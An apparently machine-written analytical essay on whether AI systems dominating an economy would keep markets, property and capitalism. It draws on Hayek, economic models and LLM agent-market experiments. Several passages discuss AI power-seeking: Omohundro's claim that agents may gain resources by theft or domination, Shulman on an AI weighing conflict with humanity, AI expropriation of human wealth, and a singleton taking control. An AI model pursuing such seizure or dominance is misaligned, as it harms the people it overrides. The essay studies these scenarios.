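# Would dominant AI systems adopt markets and capitalism for their own benefit?

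## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act, trade or sign agreements with little supervision. In a machine-dominated economy, such systems would do most of the production and make most decisions about resources. Economists have begun to ask how an economy of AI agents would function, and Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), also ask which institutions it would need. One possible answer is that the machines would keep markets, private ownership and the reinvestment of profit because these would serve their own aims, even if no one instructed them to and they had no fondness for human customs.

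Nobody has observed an economy of this kind, so the arguments for and against the claim rest on economic theory, formal models and a few experiments with current AI agents.

### Markets, property and capitalism

The claim bundles together several arrangements that can exist apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) gives the usual list of capitalism's features: private ownership of productive assets, wage labour, trade in commodities, allocation by markets, private investment and production for profit. It adds that each feature, taken singly, is far older than capitalism. For the question of what machines would do, the list reduces to three parts:

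- **Market allocation** means deciding who gets what through voluntary exchange at prices.
- **Private property** is an enforced right of one party to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it.
- **Capitalist practice** is the private ownership of capital (durable assets used to produce other things, such as chips, power plants and robots), together with production for profit, reinvestment of that profit, and the hiring of labour or its machine equivalent.

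Prices can guide the allocation of resources even when they all have one owner. For example, a company could charge its research teams an internal price for an hour of chip time, raising the price when teams queue and lowering it when chips stand idle. The chips would go to the teams willing to spend the most from their budgets. The company would still own all the chips, and the payments would only be entries in its own books.

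Real markets can also operate without private capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) treats private ownership of capital as the defining feature of capitalism and notes that markets could in principle exist under other forms of ownership. Under market socialism, for example, publicly owned steelworks and railways would trade with one another at market prices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* treats social ownership as central to a socialist economy and planning as only typical of one.

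Property can also exist without markets. A machine might own a mine, a factory and a field of solar panels, guard them and trade with nobody. A group of machines might own their tools and sell their output, but spend everything they earn on their own aims and never hire one another. That group would have both markets and property, but Marx would not have called it capitalist, because he thought capitalism required widespread wage labour.

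So evidence for one part of the claim does not carry over to the rest. For example, an experiment in which AI agents swap goods provides evidence about market allocation but very little about who will own power plants.

### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Resources stay scarce, even in a very rich economy.
2. Prices coordinate dispersed knowledge (facts relevant to allocation that many parties hold and that are costly to gather in one place) better than a central planner could.
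3. Several machines with separate aims persist. No singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with effective control over the whole economy, takes over, and the machines do not replace their separate aims with one agreed aim.
4. Exchange pays better than seizure, so ownership holds.
5. Private parties hold the productive assets and reinvest the profit.
6. The arrangement benefits the machines.

The outcome depends on which premise is false. If one machine controls everything, it has nobody to trade with. If productive assets end up in common ownership, trade may continue without capitalism. If only the last premise is false, the machines might operate under capitalism and be worse off for it.

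### Scarcity under great abundance

A resource is scarce when someone could do more of what they want with one more unit of it. Its shadow price is the extra value that unit would yield, whether or not anyone buys or sells the resource. Scarcity in this sense can exist alongside enormous wealth, since a machine with a thousand power stations still faces it if one more would help.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. Growth relaxes these limits without removing them. A joule that powers one computation cannot power another, and the same atoms cannot serve as a solar panel and a processor at once. Chips need both matter and energy, and a factory takes time to build. Location is even harder to multiply, because doubling the economy doesn't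 create a second site next to a particular power plant, and signals from a more distant site take longer to arrive. Wealth also cannot bring back time that has passed. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that agents will want resources sooner because they can then use them for longer and forestall rivals.

"Post-scarcity" can still mean that a particular good has become so cheap that nobody charges for it, or that everyone has as much food, housing and medicine as they want. Carvalho (2025), an essay on the risks of AI, allows that AI might create "a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom", although its subject is the opposite danger, a radical concentration of the economy. But the word cannot mean an end to trade-offs while some agent has an open-ended aim. For example, a machine built to prove as many theorems as possible would never have enough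 theorems in the way that a person can have enough bread.

The exception would be if every dominant system had a modest goal that could be fully met, and there were enough resources to meet them all. Shadow prices would then fall to zero and nothing would need rationing. But this would require restraint from every powerful system, including any that wanted spare resources as a defence against the others, so Premise 1 looks like the safest of the six.

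Scarcity also gives the claim the least support. It means that something must determine who gets what, but a planner or a thief faces scarcity as much as a trader does. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports that exchange arose among AI agents without economic instructions, but the conditions included chances to produce and lasting consequences as well as scarcity.

### Gains from trade

Exchange can leave both parties better off by their own aims, which is the positive reason to expect it. Suppose two machines both need chips and batteries. In a day, machine A can make 24 chips or 12 batteries, or any mixture in between. Machine B can make 4 chips or 8 batteries. A can make more of either product, but it gives up two chips for each battery it makes, while B gives up only half a chip.

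| | Machine A | Machine B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone, half a day on each good | 12 chips, 6 batteries | 2 chips, 4 batteries | 14 chips, 10 batteries |
| B makes only batteries; A spends two-thirds of the day on chips | 16 chips, 4 batteries | 0 chips, 8 batteries | 16 chips, 12 batteries |
| A then gives 3 chips for 3 batteries | 13 chips, 7 batteries | 3 chips, 5 batteries | 16 chips, 12 batteries |

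Each machine ends the day with one more chip and one more battery than it could make alone on the same schedule. Any price between half a chip and two chips per battery would leave both better off, and the price determines how they split the gain.

The example also shows that the case for trade depends on the other premises. A single owner of both machines could have them make the same 16 chips and 12 batteries without any trade. If A could seize B's whole output without losing anything, it would have 16 chips and 12 batteries instead of 13 and 7, so trade is better for A only if seizure would use up more than 3 chips and 5 batteries a day. A also gains nothing from trade if the transaction costs of finding B, bargaining with it and checking the batteries use up A's extra chip and battery.

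The gain comes from differences between the machines. Two identical machines in the same place would give up the same number of chips for each battery, so they would gain nothing from this kind of specialisation. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists perfect replication among the features that set AI agents apart from people. If machines can copy one another's skills, the remaining reasons to trade are mostly differences in hardware, location and what each already owns.

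The arithmetic also covers only one exchange. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models a network of buyers and sellers and tracks the currency that passes between them. In that model, buying from an AI agent that offers the buyer higher utility is not always the best policy, because the result also depends on where the money goes next.

### Choosing markets and being selected for them

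Gains from trade could lead to a market economy in two ways. According to the choice argument, machines would adopt markets because they see the benefit. According to the selection argument, machines that use markets would outgrow those that do not, so traders would come to make up most of the economy even if no machine planned it.

Omohundro observes in his talk that economic competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and redesign itself may look for every possible weakness in advance. It can therefore change by choice even when it has no competitors and selection cannot act on it.

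Marx's account of accumulation is close to a selection argument. According to the encyclopedia entry on capitalism, competition forces capitalists to keep accumulating to stay in business. This supports premise 5 only if rival owners and a market already exist. The economist Balazs Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, also starts with a market. He calls a price equilibrium evolutionarily stable if, when the software of a few machines changes slightly, market forces contain the spread of these "rogue machines". This tests whether an existing market can withstand such changes, but it does not show that a market would outcompete a planned economy or one based on raiding. Selection would also favor raiders that grew faster than their victims.

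Another weakness of selection as support for premise 6 is that it favors growth regardless of the machines' goals. A machine that reinvests all its chips will outgrow one that uses half of them to prove theorems, even if both were built to prove theorems.

"Benefit" could mean benefit to each machine or to machines as a group. Suppose machine C enters the market, makes batteries more cheaply than B and pushes the price down from one chip to half a chip. A gains as a buyer and C as a seller, but B can no longer do better than it did alone. Szentes reports that, under an ideal of perfect transparency, market prices in an AI economy would still lead self-interested agents to an efficient allocation. But economists usually call an allocation efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and that can be true even when B has almost nothing.

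### Economic rationality is not market behaviour

The obvious foundation for the choice argument is the theory that advanced AI systems will become economically rational. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour and would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which score each outcome by how desirable it is. He also argued that they would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

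"Economic" here refers to a theory of choice. Omohundro's talk illustrates it with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The agent would waste time and energy driving in circles, and a rival could exploit it by selling it each leg of the trip. To be safe from such losses, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An agent could do this without trading with anyone.

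When other agents are present, trade is one of several ways for a system to get resources. In a 2013 piece, Omohundro says that systems will be motivated to take others' resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder." His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would have reason to get money for chess books and tutors, and it could do so by robbing a bank.

The same piece contains a "resource balance principle" that yields prices of a sort with no market at all. Suppose that a machine divides a total amount R of some resource among its subsystems, giving x₁ to the first, x₂ to the second and so on, in order to maximise its expected utility U. At the best division, for every subsystem that receives any of the resource,

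∂U/∂xᵢ = λ

In words, one more unit of the resource must add the same amount to expected utility wherever it goes. If it would add more in the vision system than in the memory, the machine should move some from memory to vision. The common value λ is the resource's shadow price. The machine can compute it and act on it while remaining the only owner, so an argument that machines would use shadow prices does not establish that they would trade.

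Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether a rational AI trades with humans or takes from them by force depends on the expected utility of cooperation compared with that of conflict. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently overpower humanity would have less reason to attack than an equally rational AI that was sure of winning.

### Who holds which part

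Different writers defend different premises, and none of those considered here defends all six. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, both of the company Fewsats, hold the premise about prices. They follow the view, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that prices gather information about scarcity and value from many participants. But they focus on how to admit AI agents to existing digital markets, where identity checks, payment systems and interfaces are designed for human users. They do not ask whether machines in charge of an economy would choose a market for themselves.

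Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, supports part of the premise about seizure. In his model, an acquisitive superintelligence refrains from full predation under "surprisingly weak conditions". But refraining from taking everything is not the same as respecting property, since a ruler who takes half of every harvest also leaves something behind.

*The market singularity* comes closest to making the full claim. Its author, who writes on the forum LessWrong as azsantosk, runs Futarchy Labs, and the essay also favours a larger role for markets in politics. Azsantosk expects AI progress to be fast but spread across the economy. No single system pulls far ahead, because each has to buy goods and services from others to stay competitive. Firms survive by earning high returns for their owners, and power comes mostly from growing one's capital rather than from conquest.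 A balance of forces protects property, because if rogue entities could expropriate at will, they would also expropriate from one another, and growth would stop. This last step shows only that machines as a group would need property rights, since any single machine might still do better by raiding.

The essay includes a small model of human wealth. The economy grows at rate r, and AI systems capture a fraction a of capital growth, either as income for their services or by expropriation, so human wealth grows at r(1 − a). If total capital multiplies by M over the period of rapid growth and people own everything at the start, the human share at the end is M⁻ᵃ. With thousandfold growth, a capture rate of 10% leaves people with about half of all wealth, and a rate of 50% leaves them with about 3%. The final share depends only on the total amount of growth and the capture rate, not on how fast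 the growth happens.

If a is zero, the human share never changes. This matches an argument set out in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so all capital earns the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. Both texts support the idea that private capital would persist and compound, which is part of premise 5, though they are mainly about what happens to human owners.

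The essay is difficult to use in support of premise 6. Azsantosk wrote it as advice on preserving human wealth and influence, and recommends strong competition among AI systems partly because it would push their wages down, towards zero as competition approaches perfection. AI systems with only their services to sell would do badly, but those that owned capital could still prosper, and Azsantosk expects their capital to grow faster than people's.

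In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) doubt that machines with interests of their own will be common. They expect most AI agents to act as proxies for people or coalitions. They think survival-driven agents, which would hold their own resources and compete with humans for finite ones, are unlikely to predominate because such designs offer little economic value and carry considerable risk. If Yang and Zhai are right, trade between machines would mainly benefit the people those machines represent. But they assume that people will keep deciding which designs to build, and in a machine-dominated economy people might no longer make that decision.

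## Whether prices would still beat a planner

The second premise is that prices coordinate dispersed knowledge better than central planning, in which one decision-maker determines who gets what. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the best-known argument for this premise, which is that no planner could gather what people separately know in time to use it. Machines can copy their records and send them across the world in seconds, so the argument may not hold in a machine-dominated economy.

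### Hayek's argument step by step

Hayek argued that no one person ever has all the relevant facts about people's aims and the available means. If someone did, allocating resources would be a problem of pure logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions a solution must meet. An economy can try to bring those facts to a central authority, or it can send individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together.

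Whether prices or a planner works better depends on the kind of knowledge needed. Hayek accepts that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as knowing that a machine is underused, that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply, or that a steamer is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these facts, which may be useful only briefly.

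A central authority would get such facts late and with details missing. Hayek thinks economic problems arise only because of change, since an economy in which everything went as expected would need no new plans. By the time a report reaches the centre, the steamer may have sailed. The authority would also have to rely on statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, so a count of the trucks in a region would not show which one is empty and heading north.

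Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions to whoever is on the spot. That person doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, but prices supply the information they need. Hayek compares producers watching prices to engineers watching a few dials. If a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Users of tin cut back and look for substitutes, the prices of the substitutes rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it.

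He claims only that these adjustments go in the right direction without anyone ordering them, not that they are perfect. He also grants that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result, but adds that even that mind would have to attach a number to each scarce resource to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change.

The argument doesn't depend on the decision-maker on the spot being human. A machine running a mine would also have information about its rock and drills that a distant machine lacked. But the argument holds only if sending that information to the centre, or using it there, is slow, takes a lot of resources or loses some of the detail.

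### Dividing 100 units of compute

A small example shows the difference between calculating an allocation and getting the information needed to calculate it. Suppose 100 units of compute (computer processing capacity) must be divided between two tasks. Giving x units to the first task produces a value of 20√x, and giving y units to the second produces 10√y, so each extra unit given to a task adds less value than the one before.

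By Omohundro's resource balance principle, a planner who knows both functions should make one more unit worth the same in either task:

10/√x = 5/√y

This makes x four times y, so the best split is 80 and 20. The total value is about 223.6, against 212.1 for an equal split. The shadow price is 10/√80, or about 1.12, which is roughly the value a 101st unit would add.

Now suppose nobody knows both functions. One trader knows the first, another knows the second, and an auctioneer who knows neither calls out prices. At a price p, each trader wants to buy until one more unit would add only p to the value of the task, so the first trader wants 100/p² units and the second wants 25/p².

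| Price per unit | First trader wants | Second trader wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 1.25 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| About 1.12 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The auctioneer raises the price when the traders want more than 100 units and lowers it when they want fewer. The price settles at the planner's shadow price, and the compute goes to the same places the planner would send it.

If the value of the first task later rises to 30√x, the price rises to about 1.58. The second trader cuts back from 20 units to 10 without learning why, like Hayek's users of tin. A planner who had not heard of the change would keep the old split and lose about 3 of the 316 units of value available. This loss is small but would grow if the tasks changed more sharply or if there were millions of them.

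Prices have no advantage over a planner who already knows everything. Premise 2 therefore depends on how many resources it takes to get information to the planner, how quickly the planner can process it, and whether it is true.

### Central control when knowledge can move

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI lowers the first two of these costs. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the parties could join. The managers cannot cooperate without headquarters.

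The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which an investment becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of an investment's productivity that a manager could keep when working without headquarters.

The condition for central ownership comes from comparing a manager's reasons to invest. Let v be the extra output from a little more investment when the manager and headquarters have one café between them. In a third of the possible orders, the manager joins last, and the payoff is the same whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth of them, the manager joins when only headquarters is present. The extra output is then λv if headquarters owns both cafés and v if it owns neither. In the remaining half, the manager joins before headquarters does. A manager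 who owns a café can then produce αv alone, and one who owns nothing produces nothing. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always invests at least as much when it owns the cafés, so this condition is sufficient for central ownership to produce the larger surplus. If α is 0.2, any multiplier above 1.6 is enough. A lower multiplier can also give central ownership the larger surplus if headquarters' investment has a large enough effect on it.

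The result reverses when local knowledge cannot be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model that knowledge as an asset that only the manager can hold and without which the café is worthless. When headquarters works with one manager, the second café adds nothing because the other manager's knowledge is missing. Central ownership then takes away the manager's fallback income without any offsetting benefit, so local ownership is better however large the multiplier λ is, which agrees with Hayek's conclusion.

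AI moves knowledge from the second case to the first by digitising records, learning skills from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could list. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples that predate current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart later used detailed sales data to decide centrally what each store would stock.

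They treat limited attention separately. If there are N managers and headquarters can process only K of their assets, a sufficient condition for central ownership, when the managers are alike, is

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, headquarters needs a multiplier of about 1.24 to meet the condition if it can process all ten assets, and about 2.49 if it can process only five. Better AI raises K, the number of assets headquarters can process, which makes the condition easier to meet.

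Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons decisions would stay local, some of which would apply even if machines made every decision. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars must act without waiting for Earth, and trading programs gain from being close to the exchange. Contracts between machines would not cover every event, so the machine on the spot might need the right to decide. People may also outperform AI in rare situations with little data, and laws or preferences may keep people in charge of some choices. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local control may remain useful in turbulent periods.

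The model is only limited evidence against prices, because it contains none. It compares ownership arrangements, and a headquarters that owned every café could still charge each one an internal price for flour. But Hayek argued from dispersed knowledge to dispersed control, and in the model the first does not necessarily lead to the second. The model may even understate the case for central control of machines. A manager in the model needs a fallback income as a reason to invest, but a machine that shared headquarters' aim would not. Without the fallback term, central control does better whenever the multiplier is above 1.

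### Complexity, misreporting and trial

One reply is that the planner's task would grow along with its capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, in which machines multiply the contingencies that other machines have to consider. In their condition, the total number of assets (N) rises along with the number that headquarters can process (K), and only the ratio matters much. A headquarters that can process 500 of 1,000 assets is in about the same position as one that can process 5 of 10. The reply works if the economy becomes more complex faster than any one system's capacity grows, but nobody has measured either rate for an economy of machines.

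The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, following Hayek, doubts that AI could accurately predict complex systems whose parts influence one another. This is a reason to doubt a planner that must forecast what independent parties will do. A planner that controls most of the parts has less to forecast, although it still could not fully predict weather and equipment failures.

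HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, from a site that campaigns for markets, also argues that people change their behaviour to avoid a planner's reach, for instance by hoarding, which makes the planner's data unreliable. Machines could mislead a planner too. In the compute example, suppose the planner asks both task owners for their functions, and the second claims 20√y instead of the true 10√y. The planner then divides the compute equally, which raises the second owner's value from 44.7 to 70.7 but lowers the total to 212.1. In the auction, the same exaggeration would drive the price up to about 1.41, so the second owner would pay 70.7 for 50 units, their full value to that owner.

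But a market can also reward lying, in this case by understating the value of compute. If the first trader bids as though its task were worth only 10√x, the price falls to about 0.71 and the traders again buy 50 units each. The first trader gets less compute but pays so much less that its net gain rises from 89.4 to 106.1. The total value is 212.1, the same as under the deceived planner. With many bidders, no single trader could move the price this far, so the market's advantage in encouraging honesty depends on competition.

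The honesty problem also depends on separate aims. Two subsystems built to maximise the same total would have no reason to deceive their planner.

The last reply is that some knowledge does not exist until someone tries something out. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes this argument against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, among others. Its example is the Walkman, the portable tape player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's research had found no demand for a player that could not record, and demand appeared only once the product was on sale. On this account, collecting more data about customers' wants before the launch would not have helped.

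A planner could run trials too, and one with thousands of copies of itself could run many at once. Choosing which trials to fund would be harder. In a market, someone with an unpopular idea needs only enough resources of their own or one willing backer, while a planner's rejection applies to the whole economy. The Walkman had one such backer in Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, who overruled the rest of the company, but he made that decision inside a hierarchy. A planner could copy his method by setting aside some compute for projects it expected to fail.

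Cosmos Institute also argues that a system fed with recorded data cannot judge a nervous borrower the way a bank manager can. That may be true of a planner for a human economy, but if the borrower were another machine, the lender might be able to inspect its code and accounts. The AI company Thinking Machines made a broader version of the claim, describing productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" (quoted in DBx 2026, a post on the blog Cafe Hayek). Machines could copy out much of the knowledge that is tacit in people, but fast-changing facts would still be out of date by the time they reached a central planner, and private owners could still keep secrets.

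History provides no clean test of whether prices would still beat a planner. Cosmos Institute recounts that the Soviet authorities rejected Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal for a national planning network because of its cost, and that a 1973 coup cut short a Chilean attempt to plan by telex.

### How little a price carries

Prices carry little information, a weakness that matters more to machines than to people. A price with four significant digits carries about 13 bits, while two machines could exchange databases, forecasts or copies of what they have learned. In the compute example, the traders could send each other their formulas and work out the 80–20 split at once, without an auctioneer trying one price after another. The parts of a brain also coordinate directly, and a human brain split into many small ones that could communicate only by trading probably couldn't do mathematics.

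Hayek thought it was an advantage that prices carry little information, because each participant then has less to learn. This advantage is smaller for machines that can read quickly, but it doesn't disappear. If each of 1,000 machines sent a full report to every other, a single update would require 999,000 reports. Sending everything to one hub cuts the number to about 1,000, but the hub must then process them all. Prices summarise the information for receivers that can't process all of it in time.

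Prices fail most clearly as a summary when decisions depend on one another. Suppose a mine is worth building only if there is a railway, and the railway only if there is a mine. At current prices, neither project looks profitable alone. The owners need to exchange plans and commitments.

But machines can share detailed information and remain separate owners. Companies already send one another drawings and sign long contracts, so richer communication would reduce the need for prices without putting a planner in charge. Separate owners would also have to decide which messages to believe. A machine can easily exaggerate its needs in a long message because the message, unlike a bid, doesn't commit it to pay. The bandwidth objection is therefore strongest for machines that share an aim or can verify one another's reports, and weaker for rivals that can't verify them.

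### Markets inside one system

Engineers have also used markets simply as algorithms. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy processor time and storage and sell services to one another. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) describes a successor, Michael Wellman's 1993 market-oriented programming. It sets up an artificial economy in software and computes the prices at which supply equals demand, as the auctioneer did for the 100 units of compute.

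*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents based on large language models. The agents all run on the same fixed model, but each has its own instructions, which include when it should bid to act. At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for the result, so the payments pass credit back to agents that did useful early work. All agents pay rent, and the system removes those that run out of money and makes altered copies of the rich ones. The scheme descends from John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s.

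Qi and colleagues deliberately limited most of the agents. For example, some could use only one tool, and others could write only short answers. The researchers compared the population with single agents that had full access and with other ways of organising or improving agents.

| Task | Agent economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, single agent |
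| Questions about company filings | 60.0% | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, self-improving agents |
| Chip accelerator design (energy-delay product, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, specialised method |
| Data transfer program (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930, evolutionary coding system |

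The abstract reports a win on all five tasks, but the win in mathematics comes from the best run. The average run scored below the single agent, though still far above the 15.9% that the limited agents scored before training.

The results also provide more evidence about selection than about prices. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction from the company-filings task, the average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when they stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions. The bids reflect little local knowledge, because each agent's bid is fixed when it enters. No payments are made during testing, so the bids only determine which agent acts first.

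Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that such agents are not economic actors because they do not adjust their behaviour to make a profit. In their own system, agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and sell it on, and a small neural network learns how much each agent should bid. In one experiment, agents with access to different document collections gathered evidence and answered questions. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single controller running on the same model, but the market cost about three times as much per task. A controller on a stronger model succeeded on 78.8% but cost about ten times as much as the market. On a different question-answering test, the market and the controller on the same model performed about equally well, at 85.0% and 84.8%.

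This is better evidence for premise 2, because the agents set their own bids and hold different information. But the market's advantage can depend on how the agents learn to bid. With another learning method, the market in the first experiment succeeded on only 40.0% of tasks, fewer than the controller. Both versions relied on a central assessor to score each agent's relevance.

Competition also mattered. In a simulated translation market with only one agent for each pair of languages, sole buyers pushed their bids towards zero. The agents before them in the chain could not cover their costs, and the market collapsed. Adding rivals with slightly different costs restored it. Gemp and colleagues also point out that exact copies would compete away all profit and so have no reason to take part. This is a problem for machines that can replicate themselves, unless the copies differ in costs or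 in what they know.

Even if these systems succeeded completely, they would support the case for prices but not settle whether ownership is also needed. The same is true of the company that charges its own research teams for chip time. In these systems, the researchers control all the agents and the computers they run on. They can reset or delete an agent's "wealth", and the agent cannot take it elsewhere or refuse changes to the rules.

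## Whether there would be many traders or one

AI systems that ran an economy would have their own reasons to trade only if several of them kept separate aims, as the third premise assumes.

### What makes two machines two traders

Suppose two machines both aim to maximise the total number of theorems that anyone proves. The first has a spare battery that would let it prove one more theorem, while the second could prove three more with it. The first should hand the battery over. It gains nothing by asking for chips in return, because chips matter to it only for the theorems they help to prove, and it doesn't care which machine proves them. A payment could do harm by moving chips away from the machine that would use them best.

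Identical code doesn't guarantee a shared aim. Two copies of one program might each aim to maximise the number of chips it owns. Their goals would differ, so they would trade or fight like any other rivals. Copies share an aim only if their goal specifies the same outcome for all of them, such as maximising the total number of theorems proved.

Separate accounts can also create traders, as they do in the company that charges its research teams for chip time. But the company could cancel the teams' budgets whenever direct orders worked better, so this kind of market lasts only as long as its owner finds it useful.

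A million copies of an AI system that share one aim would act as a single party in any deal, so counting machines is a poor way to estimate the number of traders.

### An early lead

The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton's powers include preventing any threat to its supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine might too.

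A singleton could form if one party made a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and used its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom adds that better surveillance and mind control might then make the singleton permanent.

The value of a lead depends on how fast capacity is growing. If capacity doubles every D months, a machine that is L months ahead of an otherwise identical rival has 2^(L/D) times the rival's capacity. A six-month lead therefore gives a machine about 1.4 times its rival's capacity if capacity doubles once a year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. The leading machine may still need to bargain with its rival in the first case but may not in the second.

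Azsantosk argues that dependence on suppliers would stop any system from pulling far ahead, but this holds only while the leader can't make what it needs itself. Bostrom also notes that cryptography may make central control harder, and that people who expect a singleton to do more harm than good may resist it. He still thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. That trend is weak evidence, because it fits a world that stops at a few large powers equally well.

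Trade could continue under a singleton. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a machine acting as the singleton might do little more than guarantee security. Traders might then hardly notice it, but they would keep their property only as long as the singleton allowed it, much as research teams in a company keep their budgets only as long as the company allows it.

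Bostrom's definition also covers a world in which all advanced agents have come to accept the same values without conquest. Machines might get there by agreement.

### Goal merging

In goal merging, two or more AI systems replace their separate aims with one agreed aim that they pursue together. The programmer Wei Dai described the idea in a mailing list message. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has information that the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face higher agency costs, which arise when employees pursue their own ends.

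Two AI systems might avoid both kinds of cost. They could build a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions,

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where w is a number between 0 and 1, and then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to check the new system only once, during its construction. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, he suggests, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton.

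For example, suppose machine A cares only about theorems and machine B only about star maps. Each owns 50 units of energy, and x units of energy yield 10√x theorems or 10√x maps. While the machines are separate, each spends 10 units on guarding its property and checking the other's promises, which leaves 40 for useful work. A merged system would have all 100 units to divide. If it gives x units to theorems and y to maps, its best division satisfies

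x/y = (w/(1 − w))²

| Arrangement | Energy for theorems | Energy for maps | Theorems | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | 40 | 40 | 63 | 63 |
| Merged, w = 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| Merged, w = 0.55 | 60 | 40 | 77 | 63 |
| Merged, w = 0.60 | 69 | 31 | 83 | 55 |

Both machines gain if the weight w is between about 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.60, B would do better alone. The machines therefore still have to bargain, but over a weight instead of a price. Endowments (what each party owns before trading begins) still matter because a machine that could do well alone would refuse a low weight.

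A fixed weight can also turn out badly for one side. Suppose a new method lets every unit of energy yield one theorem or one map, however many units go to each project. With w at 0.55, the merged system would spend all 100 units on theorems and make no maps. B could protect itself by demanding a guaranteed share of the energy, but that would give it something close to private property under a shared manager.

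A more basic objection is that AI systems may have no utility functions to average. A 2023 forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, argues that they increasingly look unlikely to have explicit ones, in which case merging their aims may be no easier than merging two people's. It also compares AIs reading one another's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at one another's MRI scans. Dai's proposal partly avoids the problem of reading one another's code, because the machines inspect a system they are building together instead. But they would still have to know how to build a system with a particular aim, and developers can't yet do this reliably with neural networks.

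Dai suggests that minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined aim, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that all of them have done so. He notes that this process might stop before producing a singleton, because once only two blocs remained, there would be no third party left to check them.

The better checking that makes a merger possible would also weaken the reason for one, because trade between separate machines would take fewer resources. If reliable contracts cut the amount each machine uses for guarding from 10 units to 1, each would have 49 units left for useful work, and an equal merger would give each only one more.

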